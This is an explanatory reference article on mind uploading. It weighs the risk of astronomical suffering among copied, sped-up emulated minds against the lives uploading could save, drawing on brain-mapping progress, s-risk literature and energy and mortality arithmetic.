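# Mind uploading: the risk of astronomical suffering weighed against the lives it could save

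## What mind uploading and suffering risks are

Mind uploading is a proposed way to move a person's mind from their brain to a computer. Machines would record the brain's structure in fine detail, and a program would then reproduce its activity closely enough to think, remember and act as the person did. Nobody has done it. Researchers use the broader term "whole brain emulation" for a computer model of any particular brain, such as a fly's or a mouse's, that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a human, intended to let the person go on living as the emulation. An upload is a running emulation of a human.

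Mind uploading is appealing because a mind stored as software would not have to die with its body. If uploading works as its supporters hope, it could in principle save every life that would otherwise end. But anyone who holds a mind as software could also copy it, run it faster than a brain and keep it running indefinitely. If that mind can feel, its holder could make it suffer on an unprecedented scale. Governments, funders and scientists therefore have to choose whether to block the technology, delay it or build it.

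The choice is still open, partly because the field is so small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and think that each person who joins or leaves can change the field's course. Modest funding or discouragement might therefore have a large effect. Their report is a technical survey that excludes ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality.

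### From a brain to a running upload

The work starts with imaging the tissue. Most laboratories now fix a dead brain chemically to hold its structure in place, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. A brain preserved at death might go through the same process years later. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and they can then stain particular proteins in colour.

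Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron, or nerve cell, from section to section. People correct the errors, which are mostly places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or fused two into one. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay that accompanies the report, Schons estimates that this checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

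A connectome shows which cells connect, but not how they behave. Electron microscope images carry very little information about the receptors, ion channels and transmitters that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a cell fires. In animals, researchers partly make up for this by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until its output matches. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every cell in a human brain will probably never be possible, for physical as well as ethical reasons. Modellers would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, and it looks like the hardest step because buying more microscopes does not solve it.

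Running the model means giving every neuron an equation that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. One of the simplest equations describes a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed equations track ion channels along each branch of the cell. It is still unclear how much detail is enough. Hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the rules by which synapses change with experience may also matter, and including each would require more data.

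Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic, so that sights and touches reach the right sensory neurons and the motor neurons have something to move. This body and its surroundings would be the upload's whole world, and whoever ran the computer would control them.

A program can also imitate a person without any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the right outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation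 would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

### Destructive, gradual and nondestructive uploading

The slicing method is a form of destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the original brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, notes a widespread view that this form may be the first to become feasible, and he describes two others. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would enter a living brain. Each would attach to one neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour and connections, and then replace it. This would continue across the brain, perhaps over hours or years, until all the processing ran on a computer. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner or the same kind of device would read the brain and leave it intact. Chalmers did not foresee a suitable scanner in the near future, and none exists yet. Functional MRI, the best-known way to observe a whole human brain from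 outside, averages over many thousands of neurons at a time.

The form of uploading matters to anyone who hopes it will save them. A person who chooses destructive uploading stakes their life on the upload being conscious and being the same person, both of which philosophers dispute. Nondestructive uploading leaves the person unharmed, but their original body still ages and dies, leaving the upload behind. Gradual uploading has no single moment of transfer, which makes it easier for some people to accept, but it is by far the most distant technically because nobody can build the devices it requires.

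### What a suffering risk is

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose bad outcome would bring "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all that Earth has seen so far. Their paper is about what very capable AI might cause or prevent, but the definition covers any cause, and a population of suffering uploads would fit it. They reason that if one person can meet a fate worse than death, a civilisation might meet one worse than extinction. They point to a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients judged being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to leave their bed to be worse than death, and to people who choose euthanasia in countries that allow it.

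To sort such outcomes, they use a deliberately crude scoring system. A mainly happy life counts as +1, a life that never happens as 0, and a mainly unhappy life as −1. In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. If they still outnumber them when everyone who will ever live is counted, the outcome is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, and no later improvement makes up for the bad years. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population, not necessarily a majority, suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.

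A future can contain astronomical suffering and still contain far more happiness than suffering, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that all the suffering in Earth's history equals one trillion unhappy lives, and that a future civilisation of uploads contains 1,000 trillion lives, 99 percent of them happy. The other 1 percent is 10 trillion miserable lives, or ten times the suffering in Earth's history. Subtracting these from the 990 trillion happy lives leaves a balance of +980 trillion.

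If the same civilisation instead has 30 trillion unhappy lives and 20 trillion happy ones in its first age, and only happy lives afterwards, it goes through a net suffering outcome, but happiness far outweighs suffering over its whole history. If every later age repeats the first, suffering outweighs happiness over the whole history, and the net suffering outcome is pan-generational.

The unhappy fraction can be much smaller than 1 percent. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in torment, that would again be 10 trillion lives.

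The ledger scores a dreary life and a life of torture equally, at −1. If each of the 10 trillion bad lives in the first example counted as −100 instead, the total for the same lives would drop from +980 trillion to −10 trillion. By Sotala and Gloor's definition it would still not be a net suffering outcome, because their categories depend on the number of lives. People who weigh suffering differently could therefore agree on every fact about that future and still disagree about whether anyone should bring it into being.

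### How far the science has got

No one has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. The table, drawn from Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how quickly the amount of work done so far falls as brain size increases.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, in about ten animals | simulated worms with a few basic behaviours |
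| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too | whole-brain models that reproduce some circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | trial runs with estimated wiring |

Brain mapping has had its greatest success with the fly. The FlyWire project mapped the brain of one adult female, which has more than 50 million synapses, and proofreading the map took 33 person-years. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*. They describe it as the largest brain map to date.

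The mouse record belongs to a consortium called MICrONS. Its researchers filmed the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre to map its wiring. The block holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain has, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread a little over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, is at an even earlier stage. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included 104 that people had fully checked.

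Recording the activity of neurons lags behind mapping their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment on any animal that recorded more than 90 percent of a brain's neurons at once while resolving every spike. The best experiments recorded about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, but too slowly to follow individual spikes. The worm's complete connectome has been available since 1986, but that has not been enough to produce a full emulation. Schons may well be right to blame the difficulty of recording from an animal that twists and swings its head as it crawls.

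### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" and presented it as a step towards uploading people.

Eon's engineers combined models that other laboratories had already published. The brain came from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who treated the fly's neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units and connected them according to the FlyWire map. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that moves inside a physics program. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop between them, which repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the wiring. The program then reads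 the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into movement. That movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle. In the company's video, the fly uses taste to head toward food, stops to clean its antennae, then continues to the food and feeds.

Eon's engineers acknowledge that the brain model supplies little more than speed and direction for the walking. The rest comes from NeuroMechFly's existing controllers, which had been trained to imitate real flies and which the engineers changed slightly. Eon uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a living fly, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each should move the body. They also connected a model of the visual system, but they call its activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The brain model cannot learn, and it largely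 lacks hunger, arousal and hormones. The engineers warn against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, by contrast, attributes the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", which is hard to reconcile with the use of trained controllers.

Andregg also says the uploaded fly's behaviour is 91 percent accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the 2024 model, which had no body, scored 91 percent on 164 experimental predictions. So the number appears to describe the older model, and the fly in the video seems to have no comparable score.

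Other scientists' work gives reasons for caution. Schons points out that in the 2024 feeding experiments, most of the virtual brain was silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. He says a viable emulation must include changes in wiring through experience, hormones and other modulators, and some non-neuronal cells. No existing model has all of these, and Eon's lacks the first two almost entirely. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, points to distributed local circuits and less central control than many had assumed. If so, a model of only the brain leaves out part of what controls a fly's behavior.

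Eon showed that a wiring diagram and very simple neurons can steer a simulated body through a few behaviours whose circuits biologists had already worked out. That is interesting, but it is much less than a copy of a fly. Nobody knows whether such a model has any subjective experience. Andregg acknowledges this, takes the possibility seriously, and writes that the company is working to give the fly a richer environment than a test box.

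### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution fine enough to trace its neurons would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that collecting these images would take around 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel for a decade.

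Computing power is further along than data. Researchers at Fudan University in China have already shown that computers can run 86 billion model neurons. Their simulation used some 14,000 graphics processors and ran at roughly a hundredth of the speed of a living brain. Schons calls it the closest thing yet to a true human brain model, but it is still very far from an upload. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells.

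Cost is a more serious obstacle. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have brought that down to about $100. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human connectome would cost about $86 trillion. Schons calculates that the total cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron to map a human connectome for a billion dollars.

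The cost of mapping a mouse brain might fall a long way. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million, largely because a tracing program from Google has cut human proofreading roughly eightyfold and new protein labels make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Given how far the estimate dropped in three years, the first one was never very firm, and the new one may not be either. Schons concedes that biologists could still discover that an accurate model needs hundreds of molecular measurements per neuron.

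The dates are guesses too. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and writes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten on cost and by 20 to 50 years on the human date, which extends the range to the end of the century. In the same essay he extrapolates a price of about a hundred billion dollars for the first human connectome alone, so the estimate of tens of billions for a human emulation is especially doubtful. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation "likely a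 few decades away", but one of the institute's scientists helped to write the report, so this is hardly an independent estimate.

These dates also don't apply to uploading. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to build them. He considers transferring one person's memories and identity a further, more speculative step. This order matters for the choice between blocking, delaying and building, because a generic human emulation would save nobody from death but could still suffer, if emulations can be conscious at all. Its owner could also make as many copies as the hardware allowed.

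## The case for holding uploading back: how it could multiply suffering

The case for not making uploads at all runs in five steps:

1. Uploads can suffer.
2. Whoever holds an upload can copy it, run it faster than a brain and keep it running for as long as the power lasts.
3. Once there are many uploads, some of them will live under bad conditions.
4. Their suffering could then exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.
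5. A risk of that size justifies holding the technology back.

Philosophers dispute whether a computer program could be conscious, so the argument that uploading could multiply suffering may fail at its first step. The claim that uploads would live in bad conditions rests on guesses about who would own them and what those owners would want, although careless owners could do as much harm as cruel ones. The claims that uploads could be copied and sped up are easier to defend, because people already do both to ordinary software.

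The last step is easier to accept if building uploads is harder to undo than waiting. A society that waits can still build them later, though it can't bring back the people who died in the meantime. Once uploads exist, it may be impossible to get rid of them, because one stolen copy of a mind would be enough to start a new population.

### Who accepts the argument

The writers who developed the idea of suffering risks accept the first four steps, or something close to them, but they generally don't call for a ban on uploading.

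In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) notes that living things on a planet capture only a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilisation that collected more could run far more intelligent computation than biology does, and total suffering would grow unless very little of that computation involved suffering. Tomasik puts the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 percent. This personal estimate doesn't count happiness, so someone who expects a spacefaring civilisation to be mostly happy could accept it and still favour colonisation.

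Uploads would be only one source of the suffering Tomasik fears, along with simulated wild animals and simple programs that resemble the brain's pain circuits. He accepts that minds could run on silicon. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* draws on a thought experiment similar to gradual uploading, in which silicon chips replace neurons.

*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk to the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, an upload, refuses to serve as the virtual butler of a smart home. To break her will, an operator named Matt speeds up time for her, so she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel says that her case alone is not an s-risk because it has extreme severity but almost no scope. It would become one only if something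 similar happened to an enormous population.

Daniel defines s-risks as the worst of all risks in scope and severity, but says it doesn't follow that preventing them is the best thing anyone can do. That also depends on how likely they are, whether anyone can prevent them, and how many people are already trying. Sotala and Gloor similarly argue that a risk merits work only if it is severe, reasonably probable and possible to reduce.

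The argument for holding back is weakest here, because its fifth step needs some idea of the odds and its fourth establishes only that the suffering *could* exceed all suffering so far. Daniel says his worry differs from Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of hell outweighs every other consideration, because his rests on scientific theories and knowledge of the world. That is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't give a probability. He argues that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The two claims are compatible, since Daniel was discussing s-risks in general, but the case for holding back depends mostly on the worst ones.

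Their advice reflects these doubts. Daniel recommends some kinds of AI safety work, stronger international cooperation and more research. Sotala and Gloor want people with different values to look for measures that lower one risk without raising another. Tomasik considers trying to stop the technology outright but decides against it. He expects that somebody would keep developing it, that only extreme measures could prevent this, and that those who continued would end up with most of the world's power. He would rather strike a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering stop resisting if the builders agree to safeguards. He prefers a good chance of getting part of what he wants to a small chance of getting all of it. Anyone who accepts the first four steps and still wants a ban therefore has to show that it would stop development.

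### Five ways to multiply suffering

The amount of suffering in a population of uploads is a product of several quantities:

total suffering = copies × speed × clock time × share of time spent suffering × intensity

Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of subjective years, meaning years as the uploads experience them. A thousand copies, each running a thousand times as fast as a brain, live a million subjective years in one calendar year.

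**Copies.** Creating a new upload would take only a file transfer and a computer to run it on, whereas a new human takes nine months to gestate and many years to raise. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, adds that many copies of one person would probably cost less than the same number of different people, because the scanning and any work to make the program more efficient happen only once. The cheapest large population would therefore consist of copies of a few people, and if one of them were prone to misery, all of that person's copies would be too.

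**Speed.** To fit six months into five seconds, Matt would have to run Greta about three million times faster than a living brain. This raises the question of whether her ordeal counts as six months of suffering or five seconds. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether felt time or clock time matters to how well a life goes, with digital people among his examples, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the question as unsettled. But a dull afternoon only seems long, whereas Greta would go through as many thoughts and as much loneliness as a prisoner does in six months, so it is hard to defend counting her ordeal as five seconds of suffering.

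**Duration.** A program doesn't age. When its hardware wears out, its holder can move the file to a new machine, so the suffering could last as long as somebody kept paying for power.

**Intensity.** Nothing in evolution required the worst human pain to be the worst possible pain. Sotala and Gloor note that future technologies may allow states of mind worse than biology and psychology now permit. This multiplier is more speculative than the others because a faithful emulation would inherit the brain's limits. Somebody would have to alter it to exceed them, and nobody knows which alterations would do that without breaking the mind. The calculations below leave intensity at the human level.

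**No way out.** Extreme physical pain tends to end because the victim faints, collapses or dies. An accurate upload might faint too, since the brain controls fainting, but its holder could restore a version saved a minute earlier and continue the torture. Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that keeps criminals alive indefinitely in order to torture them. People get used to some misfortunes, though psychological research they cite suggests that on average people never fully recover from disability, divorce or the death of a spouse. Repeatedly restoring an old version would erase any adjustment the upload had made, along with its memory of what had happened. Because of that memory loss, a thousand repetitions of one terrible hour may be less bad than a thousand-hour ordeal that the victim remembers throughout.

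### What it would cost in energy

Multiplication on paper is free, but running uploads is not. The estimate that follows is this reference's own arithmetic, with rounded inputs.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An upload that matched it would use about 175 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per subjective year. Running the upload faster wouldn't reduce that total, since a mind running a thousand times faster draws a thousand times the power for a thousandth of the time. Greta's six months would take about 88 kWh. To use that in five seconds, the egg-shaped gadget that houses her in the story would have to draw 63 megawatts.

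The other input is how much human life there has been. The Population Reference Bureau's *How many people have ever lived on Earth* estimates about 117 billion births, while a worked example in Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives slightly more than 93 billion. *The scope of human experience* (2023), a supplement to the book *What We Owe the Future*, gives a plausible range of 50 to 150 billion and notes that the 117 billion estimate implies far shorter prehistoric lives than comparable recent work does.

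Years lived are a better measure here than births, because so many of those people died as infants. *A timeline of human experience* divides history into ten blocks of 170 billion years of life each, or 1.7 trillion in all. Its first block is about right, since an average of 600,000 people over nearly 300,000 years comes to almost 180 billion. Hodgeson (2022), in *Most Lives Haven't Been Lived Yet*, multiplies 100 billion people by 40 years each to get 4 trillion, but admits that 40 may be a little generous. The 1.7 trillion estimate is probably closer to the true total.

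The table compares these totals with the world's current primary energy use (all fuel and power, before conversion losses), taken as 175,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Subjective years to run | Energy at 20 watts per upload | Time at the world's present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion (what all data centres could support in a year, on their 2025 electricity) | 485 TWh | one day |
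| 1.7 trillion (all human life so far, lower estimate) | 300,000 TWh | 1.7 years |
| 4 trillion (all human life so far, upper estimate) | 700,000 TWh | 4 years |

The world generates about 30,000 TWh of electricity a year. Running enough computers to match the lower estimate would use all of it for ten years. At the rate data centres used electricity in 2025, it would take about 600 years.

Present hardware is also far from being able to run a mind on twenty watts. At the speed of the Fudan University simulation, one subjective year would take a century. If each of its 14,000 or so processors drew 300 watts, that year would use about 3.7 TWh, roughly 20 million times what a brain uses. At that rate, the data centres of 2025 could together support about 130 minds. Engineers may close the gap, and might one day build hardware more efficient than the brain.

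Counting years of life can overstate or understate the energy uploads would need to match past human suffering. If past humans spent a tenth of their lives in serious suffering, uploads in constant torment would match that suffering with a tenth of the energy needed to match their years of life. If only one upload in a hundred were in torment, the whole population would need a hundred times as much energy as if every upload were.

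Including animals makes the threshold for an s-risk much higher, because the definition covers all suffering on Earth. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012, and wild animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years. If, as a deliberately low guess, a billion animals capable of suffering have been alive at any one time for the past 500 million years, that makes 500,000 trillion animal-years, about 300,000 times the lower human total. If a year of an animal's life counted as much as a year of an upload's, running enough uploads to match that total would take as much energy as the world now uses in 500,000 years. If it counted a hundredth as much, matching it would still take 5,000 years' worth.

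The same quantity of energy leaves the Sun in slightly less than a second. At 20 watts per mind, the Sun's whole output could run about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> minds, close to the published estimate for a single star that Sotala and Gloor use. Suffering on an astronomical scale is therefore physically possible, but it would take a civilisation with vastly more energy than ours, which in practice means one that has spread into space. Tomasik's argument is about such a civilisation, not about anything the first companies to run uploads could do.

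If an upload used as much energy per subjective year as a human brain uses in a year, that year would cost $26 at 15 cents per kWh, so the cost of electricity would not stop a determined owner from making an upload suffer. At the same efficiency, one percent of the electricity data centres used in 2025 could keep 28 million uploads in misery, about as many people as live in Australia. Suffering on that scale would fall far short of an s-risk, but it is a reason for caution that requires no assumptions about space travel.

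### A forecast of digital minds

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) gives much larger numbers at much earlier dates, but he counts AI systems, not uploads, and does not measure suffering. "Digital mind" usually means any conscious computer system. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses it for AI systems with enough outwardly visible traits to make people wonder whether they deserve moral concern. His five traits are consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these but not all, and he leaves open whether any such system feels anything.

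He makes the estimate in two ways. First, he goes through possible products, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries, game characters, robots and artificial office workers, and guesses how widely people would adopt each. Second, he projects the world's stock of AI chips, assumes that a small share of it runs digital minds, and works out how many minds that share could support if each needed about as much computing as Llama-2 7B, a small language model.

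The product-based method gives a median of 253 million digital minds in 2035, with a 97.5th percentile of 20 billion. The chip-based method gives 532 million for the same year if 0.01 percent of computing goes to digital minds and chip supply grows moderately. If the share is 0.1 percent and chip supply grows faster, it gives 13.8 billion in 2035 and 284 billion in 2050. Shiller says there could be billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

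Shiller also concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on these numbers. This is compatible with the energy calculation above, which describes a different population. The minds he describes need little computing power, and companies would build most of them to serve people, so demand would limit their number first. Most would also be idle much of the time. He expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week. If all 284 billion minds in his highest projection were active for that long, they would live about 10 billion years of active life per calendar year, not much more than the 8 billion years lived by the people now alive.

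Unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated people or artificial office workers matter more for suffering, and Shiller finds that his average estimates, unlike his medians, depend heavily on them. The number of friends that people want depends on how many people there are, but the number of workers or simulations doesn't have to. Copied uploads would be most useful as workers or simulated people. If the 284 billion ran continuously, within about six years they would together have lived as many years as all past humans.

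His figures also show that the energy estimate assumes a mind needs 20 watts to be capable of suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely somebody is to create large numbers of them unintentionally. If programs that need much less computation than an emulated brain can suffer, astronomical suffering needs far less energy than the table suggests. But that possibility adds little to the case against uploading in particular, because a ban on uploads would not stop the other programs.

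### Whether identical copies count once or many times

All these totals assume that a thousand copies in pain are a thousand times as bad as one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, examines this assumption by imagining two brains that are identical atom for atom. He uses "Duplication" for the view that the brains produce two separate experiences and "Unification" for the view that together they produce only one.

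Bostrom defends Duplication. He argues that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody concerned only with suffering would have a reason to object. He also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain already exists somewhere, and under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

If identical experiences merged into one, as Unification holds, scientific evidence would also be undermined. In an infinite universe, some deceived observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin, while far more correctly measure 2.7. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because of this difference in numbers, which would disappear under Unification. Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might find another way to block these conclusions, but he expects it to be less natural than counting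 identical experiences separately.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table, with surgeons swapping matching pieces until every part has changed sides. If you are one of the brains, there is no moment when you cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that Duplication easily accounts for the scene as two matching streams of experience from start to finish.

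Software also raises the question of when one mind becomes two. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a mind and splitting every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Before the split, a signal blocked in one half can flow through the other, so the halves are one machine. Afterwards, the halves would behave differently if they received different inputs. He argues that this independence makes them two minds, even if they never diverge. If the insulation works only some of the time, he thinks there can be a fraction of an extra experience. On this account, a computer that performs each tiny operation twice for reliability and merges the results every time still holds one sufferer, while two separate machines running the same program hold two.

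Kent's thought experiment suggests instead that repeated lives count for less than distinct ones. Alice and many others are 21 and terminally ill, and there is just enough time to scan their brains. Programmers could then give each of them one emulated life, or run the same life of Alice's over and over, with no copy aware of the others. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He calls the weaker form of this intuition replication inferiority (repeats are worth less than new lives) and the stronger form replication futility (repeats are worth nothing). He extends both to near-copies, since if an exact repeat adds nothing, a repeat in which one patch of colour briefly looks slightly different can hardly add much.

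Kent was writing about lives worth living, and whether his conclusion also applies to misery depends on the reason behind it. One reason he offers is that a universe full of Alices is less interesting, but monotony doesn't make agony less bad. Another is that giving Alice every life is unfair to the rest, but the same concern for fairness would count against giving all the pain to one person. His third reason would apply to misery. Kent suggests that if consciousness depends only on how information flows, all the copies might amount to a single set of experiences, and then there would be only one pain. In support, he notes that it is hard to say whether a computer runs a program once or several times in parallel, since one can always imagine each wire as several thinner ones. Bostrom's insulation test is one answer to that puzzle, though not everyone has to accept it.

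Bostrom's view is more convincing when applied to pain. Under replication futility, a torturer with a thousand copies of one victim could reduce the wrong to that of torturing one person by keeping the copies in step. It is very hard to believe that synchronising the copies would make the torture any less wrong.

Exact copies would probably be rare. Uploads doing different jobs would diverge as soon as they received different inputs, and an isolated program that gives the same result every time is seldom worth running twice, except as a backup. The dispute matters more for near-copies, such as a thousand versions of one person in identical bare cells, or an upload that its holder repeatedly restores and puts through the same hour. If Kent's stronger intuition applied to pain, the suffering of those thousand prisoners would count as little more than the suffering of one.

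## The case for building it: the lives uploading could save

About 64 million people will die in 2026. The case for mind uploading is that most of them wouldn't have to if the technology existed. Bodies fail in thousands of ways, and doctors have to fight each one separately. A person who was uploaded to a computer would escape nearly all of them at once, provided the upload is conscious and is still the same person.

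### How an upload could outlive its body

Most deaths begin outside the brain. Népszava's *A szívkoszorúér-betegség maradt a világ legnagyobb gyilkosa, milliók halnak bele*, a Hungarian newspaper report on World Health Organization estimates from October 2026, puts deaths in 2023 at 61 million. Coronary heart disease caused about 9.5 million of them, chronic obstructive lung disease 3.6 million and lower respiratory infections 2.7 million. Many of these people had healthy brains until their oxygen supply failed. An upload needs no oxygen, and its programmers would have no reason to give its simulated body blocked arteries.

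Computers fail too, usually much sooner than people do. An upload could survive such a failure if its operator had made backups, which are stored records of the emulation's entire state at one moment. If a machine burned, the operator could load the latest backup onto another machine, and the upload would lose only what had happened since then, which would be at most a day if backups were made nightly.

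Spreading the copies over several places protects them from local disasters. Suppose fire or flood has a 1 percent chance of destroying each site in a given year, and the operator replaces lost copies at the end of the year. A single copy would last a century on average. With copies at three sites that fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million.

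In practice, failures are not independent, because a single war, bankruptcy or piece of malware could destroy every copy at once. If the yearly chance of such an event were one in 10,000, the upload would live about 10,000 years on average, and copies beyond the third would add almost no safety. The upload would still be far safer than people today, about one in 130 of whom die each year. Backups in other star systems would guard against a disaster on Earth, but the nearest star is more than four light years away, so a copy there would always lack at least the last four years of the person's life.

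An operator could also repair an upload. Comparing copies would reveal storage errors, and a sound copy could replace a corrupted one. Surgeons can't rebuild a dead patch of brain, but a programmer might be able to restore the same patch of an upload from an older backup. The person might lose some recent memories. Curing an illness that the person had before the scan would be harder, because the programmer would have to change a working mind, and that requires more understanding of the brain than copying it does.

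### Deaths that uploading could not prevent

Uploading can't help people whose brains are destroyed before anyone scans them. Some die in fires, and others lie undiscovered for days while the tissue breaks down. Dementia killed 2.1 million people in 2023, three times as many as in 2000, and it destroys cells and connections for years before death. A scan at the end would record only what was left. A scan soon after diagnosis would capture much more, but if it destroyed the brain, the patient would have to give up some good years. Strokes, which killed 6.8 million, also damage the brain, though often only part of it.

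The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s. People that old often have time to arrange a scan, but they are also more likely to have dementia. Preserving brains at death might let some people wait for a scanner that doesn't yet exist.

An upload can still die if every copy is lost or deleted. An administrator with the right password could erase a thousand uploads from a desk, whereas a murderer has to reach each victim. Hiding some copies from the administrator would help, but a thief could then run a hidden copy without anyone noticing. Backups also make it harder to die on purpose. Supporters usually promise an end to *involuntary* death, but an upload who wanted to die would need everyone holding a backup to delete it.

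Who gets scanned would depend on price. Even at Schons's target of a billion dollars per brain, mapping the brains of everyone who dies in 2026 would cost about $64 quadrillion, or some 500 times the world's yearly economic output. Engineers would have to cut the price to around $200,000 per brain to bring the total down to a tenth of that output. Running the uploads might cost much less. If computers matched the brain's 20 watts, the uploads of everyone who died that year would need about 11 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 2 percent of what data centres used in 2025.

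### The toll of a ten-year delay

The latest United Nations figures, from the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, are estimates up to 2023 and projections for later years (Our World in Data, *Number of deaths*). Statistics Times (2025) lists the projections as 63.1 million deaths in 2025 and 63.6 million in 2026, or about 174,000 a day. The UN projects that the yearly number will rise to 92 million in 2050 and 123 million in 2100 as the world's population grows and ages.

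Delaying uploading would lose lives only from the date when it would otherwise have become available. The 696 million deaths projected for 2027 to 2036, about twice the population of the United States, should not be attributed to a decision made now to delay it, because nobody could have uploaded those people anyway. On Schons's optimistic forecast, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s, and affordable uploading would come later still. Even if affordable uploading came in 2050, about 1.8 billion people would die between 2027 and the end of 2049.

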